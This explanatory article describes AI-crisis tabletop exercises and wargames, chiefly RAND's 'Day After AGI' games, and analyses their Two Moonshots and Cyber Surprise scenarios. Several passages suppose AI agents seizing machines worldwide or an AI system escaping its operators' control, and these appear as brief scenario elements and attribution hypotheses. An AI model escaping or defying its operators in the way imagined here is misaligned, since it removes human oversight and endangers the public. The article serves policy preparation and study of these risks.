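# Tabletop exercises and wargames on how governments would respond to sudden advanced AI

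## What these exercises are and how they are run

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which players in assigned roles decide how to respond to a scripted crisis. Hospitals, energy companies and police forces use them to rehearse for disasters and cyberattacks. Since about 2020, researchers and think tanks have also used them to explore what a government would do if artificial intelligence suddenly became far more capable, a situation with no precedent. In one game, a company tells the White House that it has built human-level AI. In another, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instruction) take over machines around the world and nobody can stop them. Many of the players are current or former officials of the kind who would have to deal with such an event.

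*Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) reviews academic work on exercises in computing and cybersecurity. In a typical exercise, the organisers move the story forward with injects, which are pieces of new information that they write beforehand and give to the players as, say, an e-mail or a news article. A facilitator runs the session, keeps the discussion going and leads a review at the end. Most exercises take a few hours, or a few days at most. Players need little more than pen and paper, because the organisers want to see how a team communicates and makes decisions. The organisers deliberately give the team more information than it can comfortably handle.

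In a wargame, players' decisions, often those of opposing teams, change what happens next. In a tabletop exercise, the organisers usually fix the order of events in advance, so a team can make a terrible decision and still receive the same next inject (a new development presented to the players). Vykopal and colleagues found that the published work deals mostly with linear exercises like these. Organisers use the two terms loosely, though, and RAND, the American non-profit research organisation behind several of the exercises on advanced AI, calls its own both "exercises" and "games".

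### Why play out something that has never happened

Most of the scenarios center on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, but more precise definitions differ. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, contrast two approaches. One defines AGI as AI that can perform every intellectual task a person can, at least as well as the person. The other focuses on whether such a system can rapidly reach superhuman ability. In a crisis, an official who holds the first definition may take a company's announcement of AGI as news of a large and very able workforce, while one who holds the second may think the government has weeks to act.

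A capability jump is a sudden, large gain in an AI system's abilities that outsiders did not expect. A jump could come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to help build better AI faster, those better systems speed up the work again, and years of progress happen in months. Researchers disagree about how far this loop could run before a shortage of computer chips, or the time that experiments take, slowed it down.

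A government might learn late of a jump in AI capabilities for ordinary reasons. The company that trains a new model has it before anyone outside does, and can use it for its own research without ever selling it. The staff who test the model have the results. A company in the lead may keep quiet to avoid alerting its rivals, and one that wants public money may exaggerate. An official who hears of a breakthrough therefore still has to find someone able to check the claim, and most of the people who could check it work for AI companies.

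Smith and colleagues doubt that the US government can deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance. They expect American policy to develop in response to crises and particular incidents, because AGI's effects could be very large but nobody knows what form they will take. A government can still prepare by making contingency plans, and Smith and colleagues see games as a way to start. When researchers don't know which factors matter in a problem, or how those factors affect one another, they can give experienced people an invented scenario and see which factors the participants' arguments depend on.

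These exercises differ from the ones an energy company runs. The company has an incident plan, and its exercise tests whether staff follow the plan and whether the plan works. For a crisis over AGI there is hardly any plan to test, so the organisers are interested in the discussion itself, especially the moments when players find that they lack a fact, a tool or a procedure.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercise, step by step

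RAND runs its exercises through a platform it calls Infinite Potential. Four of the six exercises in the table at the end of this section follow its "Day After" method, which Smith and colleagues describe in detail.

RAND invites 10 to 16 people, whom it chooses for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge, to a two-hour session that requires no preparation. It kept the format this light so that it could repeat the same scenario with many different groups, reasoning that nobody yet knows whose experience will be relevant. The short session limits depth, since 16 players would have seven and a half minutes each even if the briefings took no time.

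The players usually act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level committee of the US National Security Council that advises the president in a crisis. One might represent the Treasury and another the State Department. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. RAND asks for what it calls light role-play, in which players represent the interests of their post but need not imitate the person who holds it. Some groups drop the roles and answer from their own experience.

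The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future. RAND chose this short horizon because AI is improving quickly and it wanted to see what a near-term crisis could look like. Players must assume that politics, foreign relations and known technical weaknesses remain roughly as they are today, except where the scenario differs. This rule also stops players from solving the crisis with an agency or defence system that does not exist.

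In the first turn, a subject expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis, and the players ask questions. The facilitator then takes them through their objectives, their options and the likely consequences of each. The players have courses of action that their fictional staffs drew up, and they must recommend a path to the president.

The second turn is set later, for example after one week in the Robot Insurgency scenario. It begins with another expert briefing, in which the situation has usually worsened but sometimes has just taken an unexpected direction. The group goes through its objectives and options again. At the end, the facilitator asks the players to reassess their first-turn answers in light of what they now know.

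Some sessions have one more step, which RAND calls backcasting. The players return to the time before the crisis and consider what the government could have done to prevent it or soften its effects.

Throughout the exercise, a notetaker records three things. The first is key issues, meaning the judgements that the players' recommendations depended on and the information they wanted in order to make those judgements. After a cyberattack, one such issue is attribution, or establishing who or what caused it. The second is capabilities that players wished the government had, such as a team able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model within days. The third is playbooks, which are response plans prepared before a crisis that set out who does what and under which authority, such as a plan for shutting down vulnerable infrastructure without cutting off people's water.

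The government can act on each of the three now. Intelligence analysts could start early on the question behind a key issue, and a missing capability or playbook may be worth building or writing. Notetakers record what players ask for and what the conversation implies they would need, so some findings depend on the notetaker's judgement. RAND's analysts later compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario and publish an after-action report on what players discussed and decided and what the organisers concluded. A Day After exercise has no winner, and a group does not have to reach agreement.

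### Where the method comes from

The name and structure date from the end of the Cold War. In *"The Day After..." Study*, which the US Air Force paid for, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) wanted to know how Washington would think about the spread of nuclear weapons once the Soviet threat had gone. Their four scenarios were a loss of central control over the Soviet arsenal, a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East, a nuclear attack on an American ally in Korea, and a nuclear conflict in South Asia. The 239 participants included military officers, congressional staff, defence analysts and journalists. They filled 345 places across the four series, so many came more than once.

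Groups of six to 12 acted as advisers to the president, and each step ended with a decision memo to him. In the first step, "The Day Of", a critical change upset the nuclear balance. In the second, "The Day After", somebody had used a nuclear weapon. In the last, "The Day Before", the players went back months or years and asked which policies, adopted in the present, would make the disaster less likely or less damaging.

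Millot and colleagues considered several other methods before choosing this one, and their reasons still apply to AI. A literature review would have captured only the small part of the policy world that publishes. Interviews would have taken too long. A questionnaire would have produced percentages that looked more precise than they were, because the team could not draw a random sample and the answers would have depended heavily on the wording. They also rejected a two-sided game, with one group playing the United States and another a new nuclear power, because each game might have taken a different course, leaving the team with little to compare. Running such games would also have kept the researchers too busy to watch the players.

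They wrote that their findings had no statistical weight, but they believed they had identified the schools of thought that would dominate the debate in Washington.

RAND soon applied the method to a technology that policymakers barely understood. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an exercise on attacks through computer networks, run six times between January and June 1995 with officials and people from the telecommunications industry as players. The scenario was a conflict with Iran around the year 2000 that threatened Saudi Arabia. The researchers revised the exercise as they went, and found that the longer players spent on the subject, the more serious the players thought it was. Today's AI exercises closely resemble this series because the technology is new, the experts work largely in industry, and officials have to learn the subject while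 deciding what to do about it.

*Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009), a blog post on gaming methods, identifies the return to the day before as the feature distinguishing the method from other crisis exercises. Only some sessions in the two-hour AI format include it.

### Games with an opponent in the room

The players in a Day After exercise are all on the same side. They may quarrel, but they sit at one table, hear one briefing and advise one president, and the second turn follows the script whatever they recommended in the first. The economist Thomas Schelling would not have called this a game. In a 1964 exchange quoted by the same blog, he said a game needs "at least two separate decision centers", neither of which knows what the other is planning. He argued that only then can the organisers produce misunderstanding, bargaining, dares and intimidation, which no person or team can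 produce alone.

The lack of an opponent is a serious omission in AI exercises, because much of the worry about AI concerns rivalry. A group playing the Principals Committee can discuss how Beijing might read an American threat, but nobody in the room is playing China. One remedy is to add an opponent. In the exercise behind *Red Kraken*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, members of two House committees played the American side and an AI agent played China. The organisers had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and on more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

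Other organisers give up the two-hour limit. Intelligence Rising, a game about competition between states and companies as AI advances, ran for almost 200 hours over 43 sessions, or between four and five hours a session. Players have time to make a plan, see a rival spoil it and try something else. But the organisers lose the ability to compare groups, which Millot and colleagues wanted to protect. When every session follows a different course, it is hard to tell whether two groups decided differently because they thought differently or because they faced different situations. The Day After format is better for learning what American officials would ask for in a given emergency, but much weaker for learning how a crisis between two governments might grow, since the organisers have decided that beforehand.

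### The exercises and their numbers

Shortly after the first after-action report came out in October 2025, RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs over the previous year, each using one of nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 27 player hours a run, or 13 to 14 people in a two-hour session, which fits the format. RAND's undated page *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the "hundreds".

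These totals overlap with the counts for single scenarios, so adding them together would overstate how many games RAND has played. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs, and Smith and colleagues cover four. Girven's total of 52 covers both scenarios. Smith and colleagues also planned to pool their results with those from other scenarios, so a RAND summary across scenarios will count some of the same games again.

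RAND has since published *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), about a scenario involving an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used the same method with officials in three European countries, who played members of a cabinet. In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, worked with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister, on the full-day exercise behind its *AI National Security Scenarios*.

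| Exercise | Organiser | Dates | Runs | Players | Opening crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots (Predd and colleagues) | RAND | Report: October 2025 | 6 | Ten to 16 a run is the standard format | US intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months |
| Robot Insurgency (Smith and colleagues) | RAND | Two months from spring 2025; report: October 2025 | 4 | 50 in all, 11 to 14 a run | A cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles |
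| Viral Uplift (Shenk and colleagues) | RAND | Report: April 2026 | 10 | 119 in all | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic |
| European exercises (Shamir and colleagues) | RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI institute | Report: July 2026 | 3: Germany, the Netherlands, France | 15 to 20 senior officials a run | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks on a large scale |
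| Canadian exercise (CIGI) | CIGI and the Privy Council Office | Spring 2025 | 1 full day | People from government, universities and business | Several AI and national security scenarios, with breakout groups |
| Intelligence Rising | The game's own facilitators | September 2020 to July 2024 | 43 | Players representing states and companies | Competition over advanced AI as the technology develops |

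## Two Moonshots: an American company tells Washington it has AGI

RAND's first published report on its AGI games describes a scenario in which the US government receives two claims about AI that it cannot readily confirm. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI, and asks for direct government support.

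Predd and colleagues ran the scenario six times, with players advising the president as members of a fictional Principals Committee. At RAND's usual group size, six runs would have 60 to 96 seats in total. Girven lists policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders among the players in the whole series. He wrote that even experienced policymakers struggled in Two Moonshots because they faced technical and geopolitical uncertainty at the same time.

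Players first had to decide whether to believe the company's claim that it had AGI. They often recommended investing in American AI and relaxing energy regulations, and they looked for ways to give AI companies government data. Some wanted to act against China's programme, while others wanted to reach an understanding with Beijing.

### Checking the two claims

A plan to reach AGI in 12 months assumes that a country with enough money can build it in about that time. Predd and colleagues found that players had to judge this technical claim, although the intelligence concerned only a decision and a deadline. A government can spend $200 billion and still fail. American capital spending on AI already runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, as a commentator notes in The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, so $200 billion isn't extraordinary. If Chinese laboratories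 were short of advanced chips, more money might not help them much, because US export controls restrict which chips they can get.

The American company's claim ought to be easier to check, since American officials can reach the model and the people who tested it. But the company holds the evidence, and its request for help gives it a reason to exaggerate. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by Transformer, traces how technology companies have cited competition with China when asking for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the "AI War". Transformer acknowledges that some of these executives are sincere, but an official can't tell whether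 a particular request is sincere without examining the system.

The request also raises the question of why a company with a machine that can do the work of its own engineers needs the government. It might want electricity and chips to run many copies of the system, protection from Chinese spies, or data that only the government has. Officials could learn a good deal from the answer, because whatever the company asks for is something its AGI cannot yet get for it.

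The order of the two turns probably helped the company's case. By the time it asks for support, the players have spent half the session on a Chinese programme with a 12-month deadline, and a refusal can look like conceding the race. All six runs put the China turn first, so they don't show how a committee would have treated the same request without it.

### Which official would need to know what

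Officials would need more than a single test score to judge the claim. They would need to know which threshold the company used and whether it chose that threshold before seeing the results. They would also need outsiders to test the model on problems it could not have seen in training, because a model can score well on questions it has already seen. They would want to know how much human help and computing power went into each success. The most informative test would be to let the system do AI research for several weeks with little supervision and see what it produces.

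Even a reliable answer to "is it AGI?" would be of limited use to the Treasury Secretary, who would have to decide a different question. The questions listed for each official in the table below are inferences from the responses players discussed and each department's ordinary duties.

| Official | Decision | What the official would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Secretary | Whether to treat the claim as established, and whether to tighten controls on chip exports | How the model performs on tests that the company neither wrote nor saw |
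| Treasury Secretary | Whether to put public money into the company | Whether a lack of money is holding the company back, and what the public would get in return |
| Energy Secretary | Whether to speed up power projects | How much electricity the company needs, where, and by what date |
| Director of National Intelligence | What to tell the president about China | How close Chinese laboratories are, and whether they could copy or steal the American model |
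| Secretary of War (Defense) | Whether to share military data and prepare new defences | What the system can do now in cyber operations and weapons design, and how reliably |
| Secretary of State | Whether to approach Beijing, and what to tell allies | How Beijing would interpret American support for the company |
| Attorney General | Which legal powers to use | Whether the government may inspect the model if the company refuses |

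The players had little to put in the right-hand column. Predd and colleagues report that the players wanted the government to understand advanced AI at home and abroad, and to have the staff and procedures to support that understanding. They also wanted a framework for dealing with the private companies that build it, so that the two sides would not start from nothing when a company made an announcement like this one.

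Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency game, about AI agents that attack infrastructure, wanted something similar. Smith and colleagues report that the players were unsure what form it should take, with some suggesting a team inside the government and others a rapid partnership with AI companies. In Two Moonshots, such a partnership would create a conflict of interest, because many of the outside experts would come from the company's competitors. A competitor might gain from casting doubt on the company's claim to have AGI, or from confirming it if the resulting alarm brought public money to the whole industry.

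RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, which draws on 26 games about economic and social disruption, similarly advises the government to build its own capacity to evaluate the most advanced AI systems and to stop relying on what the companies report. The agreement is some evidence for the recommendation because the scenarios were different, although RAND ran both sets of games with the same method.

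### Money, power and data

The players debated which bottleneck was slowing AI companies down. Capital and energy were popular answers because training and running large models takes data centres full of specialised chips, which are expensive and use a lot of power. It's less clear that more money or looser energy rules would make a difference within 12 months. A new power station or transmission line can take years to build even with permits in hand, so looser rules would mainly help projects that had their equipment ready and were waiting for approval. Companies could get money faster, but they can't buy chips that no factory has made yet.

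Data would be quicker to hand over. Predd and colleagues report that players saw opportunities to give AI companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Government agencies own scientific measurements and intelligence records that a company could not collect from the internet. Outside the game, the US government has taken a step in this direction with the Genesis Mission, which Axios' *AI+ Government* describes as an effort to boost research, partly by encouraging the government to share information with industry and universities.

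Classified data is a harder case. A model can reproduce parts of its training data, so a company that trained on secrets would have to guard the model itself as a secret. Chinese agents would have one more reason to steal it. If the company's claim turned out to be exaggerated, the government would have spread its secrets more widely for a good model that was not AGI.

### Whether being first would last

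Players disagreed about how hard to push partly because they disagreed about first-mover advantage, the lasting lead that many people expect a state or company to gain by reaching AGI first. They debated how the United States would be at risk if China reached AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether such a lead would last and what the leader could do with it.

According to The Washington Times (2025), Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global risks, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might bring a first-mover advantage through the "sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon". *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025), by other RAND researchers, suggests that such a weapon might overwhelm a rival's intelligence systems, its cyber defences and the channels through which its people get information.

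The commentator in The Cipher Brief rejects this whole picture, arguing that AI improves continuously and that no single threshold gives a country a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one. The commentator puts the American lead over China at two to three months, down from more than a year, and says the economic gains go to whoever spreads AI through the economy fastest.

Both sides could be right about the size of the lead, because the main question is whether the leader can use it to stop the other country from catching up. In ordinary software, a competitor can close a three-month lead in about three months. If the leading system could disable the other country's defences, three months might be enough to make the lead permanent, provided that the attack worked and the leader's government was willing to order it.

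Predd and colleagues found that players' views on this question influenced how seriously they took options that might help American AI but damage strategic and crisis stability. Crisis stability means that neither side thinks, in a tense moment, that it must strike first. Strategic stability is broader and means that neither side sees a gain in starting a war or an arms race. A crash programme could harm both if Beijing concluded that it had only months before it lost for good.

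Two players can agree on every fact about an emergency programme and still give the president opposite advice if they disagree about whether the loser of the race can catch up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the programme raises the chance of the United States being first from 50 to 70 percent and adds five percentage points to the chance of a military crisis with China. A player who thinks the loser will be subordinate forever may find the added risk worth taking, because the programme cuts the chance of permanent defeat by 20 points. A player who thinks the loser will catch up in six months may not, because the programme only makes a six-month wait less likely.

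This calculation leaves out safety. The emergency programme allows less time for testing, so it may also raise the chance that the winning system escapes its operators' control, whichever country built it. Predd and colleagues found that players who thought more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or accelerating America's. Players who emphasised safety were willing to give up an absolute advantage over China to reach an understanding with Beijing.

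### The decision table

Predd and colleagues summarise the effects of the two judgements separately. The table combines them and gives a recommendation only where both findings support the same one.

| | Gives safety risk much weight | Gives safety risk little weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Believes in a lasting first-mover advantage** | *Not filled.* Belief in the advantage went with aggressive advice, and concern for safety went with seeking an understanding with Beijing | Counter China's programme or accelerate the American one, quickly and outside the usual process |
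| **Doubts a lasting first-mover advantage** | Seek an understanding with Beijing, even at the cost of an absolute advantage | *Not filled.* The two findings do not yield a clear recommendation |

The empty cell at the top left matters most, since someone who thinks that AGI could both decide the contest with China and escape human control has the most at stake. Some of the players who favoured an understanding with Beijing may well belong there, since it would be strange to speak of sacrificing an absolute advantage over China without believing that one existed. But a person with the same two beliefs could argue that the United States should hurry because it would be more careful than China once it had AGI. A player choosing between these positions would have to judge whether China would keep an agreement and whether the United States could both hurry and be careful.

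A player in the empty bottom-right cell would have little reason for emergency measures. Ordinary industrial policy would be enough, and the government could take its time assessing the company's claim. The Cipher Brief's commentator comes close to this position.

Mitre described the conflict between the two columns in an interview that RAND published. He said a national push like the Manhattan Project makes sense for anyone whose main concern is the lead, but it might spur China to race as well. A moratorium would deal with the danger of a rogue AI, but it might let China move ahead. Mitre wrote the RAND paper on AGI's national security problems with Joel Predd, the lead author of the Two Moonshots report. So the game's designers were already thinking about this trade-off, and the players' arguments may have settled on it partly because the scenario steered them there.

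RAND researchers have also modelled the choice mathematically. As RAND describes it, each competitor decides whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefit of being first against the perceived risks, which include loss of control, misuse by non-experts and war between great powers. The result suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration, though the researchers say the model omits much of the real competition.

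If the model is roughly right, players who wanted an understanding with Beijing had chosen the harder course. The researchers who studied US-China incentives for RAND think both governments have reason to cooperate, because neither wants a war by miscalculation and neither can deal alone with the misuse of AGI. But they don't expect the two to cooperate without a deliberate diplomatic effort. They cite a modest precedent, a November 2024 agreement between the two countries' leaders that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. An agreement on AGI would also raise the problem from the second turn again, in a worse form, because each government would have to check what the other's laboratories were doing.

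Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), propose a course that fits neither column. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* argues that the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage is itself dangerous because it drives an all-out race. They propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and build defences against an opponent's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Much of this would be worth doing whether or not the company has AGI. But the strategy would fail if, as the most worried players imagined, the first mover's weapon could beat every defence.

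In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to bring the camps together by treating their aims as dependent on each other. They want people to keep meaningful control of their lives alongside AI, and they think nobody can build the institutions for that unless the rival powers remain stable enough in the meantime.

### How much time there was, and what haste would cost

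Players' recommendations also depended on how much time they thought they had, and Predd and colleagues traced this to what each player meant by AGI. The company had picked its own threshold, so players could supply their own definitions. Players who pictured a very capable worker could give the government months to write rules. Those who pictured a system that rapidly improves itself saw even China's 12-month deadline as a distraction, because the contest might be over well before then.

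Some researchers avoid tying their advice to a definition of AGI. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast, Mueller says that most of what he and Frelinger argue would apply to any future AI with similar capabilities, whatever people call it. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting of policymakers and experts, including two members of Congress, who broadly agreed that the dangers emerge as AI systems become more capable, not at a single milestone. If they are right, a committee would do better to ask what the company's system can now do that its predecessor could not, and who could be harmed by it, than to argue about whether the system is AGI.

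The players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which Predd and colleagues note would require bypassing the government's traditional processes. Those processes are slow by design. A national security decision normally passes through working groups from several departments and then a committee of deputies before it reaches the Principals Committee. Congress has to approve new spending. Agencies usually publish a proposed rule and take comments before changing it, large energy projects often need environmental reviews, and company staff need security clearances to see classified data. An emergency programme involving new spending, energy projects and classified data would face all these requirements within the same few weeks.

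Emergency powers would let a president skip some of the steps at which somebody might notice that the company had exaggerated. A deputy's staff might ask for the test results, for example, or a congressional committee might call a competitor to testify. The more urgent the company makes its claim sound, the less checking it is likely to face, whether or not the claim is true. The kind of framework players asked for could partly solve this problem if the government and the companies agreed on it before any announcement. Government testers could already have access to new models, and officials could decide beforehand which test results would justify which emergency measures.

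## Cyber Surprise and Tsunami: a Chinese breakthrough and rivalry between states

In Cyber Surprise, another scenario in RAND's Day After series, American intelligence agencies discover that China has a working AI system called LING MAO, which can analyse computer code, write new code and repair security flaws. As China starts using it, the United States begins to lose its long-standing access to Chinese computer networks, because China is fixing, at unprecedented speed, the flaws that American agencies relied on.

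Over the following week, hackers attack American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Taiwan suffers crippling cyber disruption just before a major typhoon, which threatens the island's chip production and communications. The evidence points to Beijing but doesn't prove that the Chinese government ordered the attacks. An AI system could have escaped its operators' control, or somebody else could be exploiting the confusion.

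RAND ran the scenario six times in 2025 and published its report in March 2026. According to Faster, Please!'s *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about the report, the players included RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials. As in Two Moonshots, they played the Principals Committee. Many argued for aggressive action against China. They discussed sabotaging LING MAO or exploiting any remaining access to Chinese networks, and some raised the possibility of an intelligence operation to obtain the model. The article gives no count, so "many" could mean a majority in every session or a few forceful people in each.

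LING MAO does the work of software engineers, and the scenario doesn't require it to match people at anything else. The players could therefore skip the argument over what counts as AGI, which had divided players in Two Moonshots. Faster, Please! concludes that defence planners may need to worry about systems like this one, which speed up a conflict beyond a rival's ability to respond, before they worry about superintelligence.

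### Why repairs looked like a threat

Players feared that China had gained a decisive advantage by fixing its own software, which is about the least aggressive thing a government can do in cyberspace. They feared this because of how intelligence agencies get into foreign networks.

An agency usually enters through a software flaw or with a stolen password, then installs hidden programs so that it can return. It regularly loses some of these routes, for example when a manufacturer finds a flaw and issues a patch to correct it. The agency can tolerate this as long as it finds new routes about as fast as it loses old ones. If an AI system can read through a country's software and fix hundreds of flaws a week, the agency loses routes faster than it can replace them.

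The United States would then know less about what China was doing, including with LING MAO. It would also lose some of its ability to retaliate against Chinese networks, which might have helped deter China from attacking.

The most direct danger comes from software that both countries use. Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the finder means to fix it or exploit it. If LING MAO finds a flaw in a widely used program and China quietly repairs its own copies, China knows a way into every American company that runs the same program. Something similar happened in 2017, when the WannaCry attack spread around the world through a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency had known about. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

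This is a version of the security dilemma in international relations, in which one country's effort to protect itself makes its rival less safe, and the rival responds as if attacked. In this case, China had only been repairing its computers.

### The "use it or lose it" argument

Several players described the situation in "use it or lose it" terms. The phrase comes from nuclear strategy. A country that keeps its missiles in fixed silos may lose them in a surprise attack, so a leader who thinks enemy missiles are on the way has a few minutes to decide whether to launch. In Cyber Surprise, the United States stood to lose its access to Chinese networks. Spelled out, the argument for acting quickly has five steps:

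1. The United States needs access to Chinese networks in order to sabotage LING MAO or copy it.
2. LING MAO is closing off that access, and American agencies can't replace it quickly.
3. An operation against LING MAO therefore has its best chance of success today.
4. If the United States does nothing, China may gain a lasting advantage.
5. A lasting disadvantage would be worse than whatever China does in retaliation.

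Anyone who accepts all five has a reason to act before knowing who carried out the attacks. An example with invented numbers shows how much that reason depends on the shrinking access. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that LING MAO would give China a lasting advantage, and that preventing this is worth 100 points to the United States. Sabotage has a 60 percent chance of success if the president orders it today. Chinese retaliation would subtract 20 points whether or not the sabotage works. Acting today is then worth 10 points on average, which is half of 60, minus 20.

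Suppose that a month of investigation would settle whether LING MAO is as dangerous as it looks. If American access stayed the same during that month, waiting would be better than acting immediately. Half the time, officials would learn that the danger was not real and do nothing. The other half, they would act and gain 40 points, for an average of 20. But if China's repairs cut the chance of success from 60 to 20 percent in the meantime, an operation at the end of the month would gain 20 points and lose 20, so waiting would be worth nothing.

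| | Act today | Investigate for a month, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| **American access stays the same** | 10 points | 20 points |
| **American access shrinks** | 10 points | 0 points |

The two rows differ only in the deadline. LING MAO is equally dangerous in both, and the evidence against China is equally weak. A group that hears access is vanishing can therefore move from wanting an investigation to wanting an attack without learning anything new about China's intentions.

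The result of the example depends most on step five. If retaliation took away 35 points, acting today would lose five points on average, and the president should hold back even though the access would disappear. Players recognised that China might retaliate, and some thought the danger of a lasting shift in power could justify the risk. China would have many ways to respond. In February 2024, American security agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had got into the systems of US energy, water, transport and communications companies, apparently to prepare to disrupt them in a crisis. A strike against LING MAO could prompt China to use that access. Chinese officials who expected the Americans to find the hackers would then face the same deadline, and would have to use their access or lose it.

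There are reasons to doubt step four as well. Publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) identifies three characteristics that have confined most of them to tactical uses, where they help with a particular task without changing the course of a conflict. Sulmeyer expects AI to reshape all three, though not equally. The players' fear therefore has some basis, but better hacking has not usually given a country a lasting advantage over its rivals, and LING MAO would have to break that pattern.

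Step two is the easiest to change in advance. During the Cold War, the United States reduced the pressure to launch its silo-based missiles by putting others on submarines, which an enemy could not find and destroy in a surprise attack. A president who knew that those would survive could wait. The cyber equivalent would be an ability to keep essential services running, and to respond by other means, after losing access to Chinese networks. Frelinger and Mueller's proposed strategy of making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing for AI-enabled weapons would have this effect, but a committee couldn't carry it out in the week the scenario covers.

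### Sabotage, spying and theft

The three ideas that players raised make different demands on the access that was left, and they get in one another's way.

Sabotage could mean damaging the data centre that runs LING MAO or corrupting the stored model. If China kept a backup out of reach, it could restore the system, so sabotage would probably only delay China. The usefulness of the delay would depend on what American engineers did with it, such as repairing the flaws in American software that LING MAO could have found. Sabotage could also end American access to the system, because Chinese investigators would search for the cause and might discover how the Americans had got in.

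Using the remaining access to spy would be quieter than attacking. It could also tell the committee how capable LING MAO was and whether Chinese officials had ordered the attacks, the questions players most needed to answer. An agency that attacked first might learn nothing more. It could get the benefit of both by spying first and attacking later, but each week of spying would leave fewer ways in for the attack.

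Faster, Please! calls the plan to acquire the model "the Firefox Gambit", after the 1982 film in which an American pilot steals an advanced Soviet fighter. Unlike stealing an aircraft, copying an AI model leaves the owner with the original, so the operation would reduce the American disadvantage without removing any Chinese capability. American engineers could use the copy to look for flaws in their own software and to learn what kinds of flaw LING MAO tends to miss. The United States would first have to move the model's files, which can run to hundreds of gigabytes or more for a large model, out of a network that China was securing.

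China would also probably react differently to the two operations. Governments spy on one another constantly and seldom treat being spied on as a reason for war. They react more strongly to sabotage, particularly during a crisis over Taiwan. But Chinese engineers who found American software inside LING MAO's data centre might not be able to tell whether it was meant for spying or sabotage, since the same hidden program can copy files or delete them. The Chinese leadership would then, like the American committee, have to judge an opponent's purpose from incomplete evidence, and might choose to assume the worst.

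### What players did not know

Players lacked reliable intelligence on what LING MAO could do, how far comparable American models had progressed, and who was behind the attacks.

The strangest gap in the committee's knowledge was about American models, because the information was in their own country. It also bears directly on "use it or lose it". If an American company already had a model as good as LING MAO, the government could use it to repair American software at once. Intelligence agencies could use the same model to search for new routes into Chinese networks, so losing the old routes would matter less. If American models were two years behind, the case for sabotage would be stronger. The committee didn't know which was true, so it could not judge whether it was about to lose its access for good. The people who did know were at a few private companies. Two Moonshots players had the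 same trouble when an American company claimed to have AGI.

Attribution was harder because all three explanations fitted the evidence, and which responses make sense depends on which explanation is true. The entries in this table are inferences from the scenario. The table includes contacting Beijing and repairing American systems for comparison.

| Response | If Beijing ordered the attacks | If an AI escaped its operators | If a third party attacked |
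|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage LING MAO | Could slow the attacks, and invites retaliation | Could stop the AI, or could disrupt the Chinese engineers who are trying to stop it | Strikes a country that did nothing, while the attacker carries on |
| Spy through the remaining access | Could uncover the orders | Could reveal alarm among the operators | Finds no Chinese orders, which is only weak evidence of innocence |
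| Copy the model | Lets American engineers study a weapon in use | Lets them study the runaway system, at some risk of releasing it again | Helps American defences in general, but may do little against this attacker |
| Contact Beijing | Gives Chinese leaders a chance to back down, or to lie | Lets the two governments work together on stopping the AI | Lets China offer evidence that it was not responsible |
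| Repair and isolate American systems | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

Only the last row is the same in all three columns. Crisis planners call a step like this a no-regret action because it is worth taking whichever explanation proves true. It still has a downside, since a bank that disconnects its systems to keep hackers out also stops its customers' payments. Sabotage has the widest range of outcomes, and the shrinking access added the most urgency to it.

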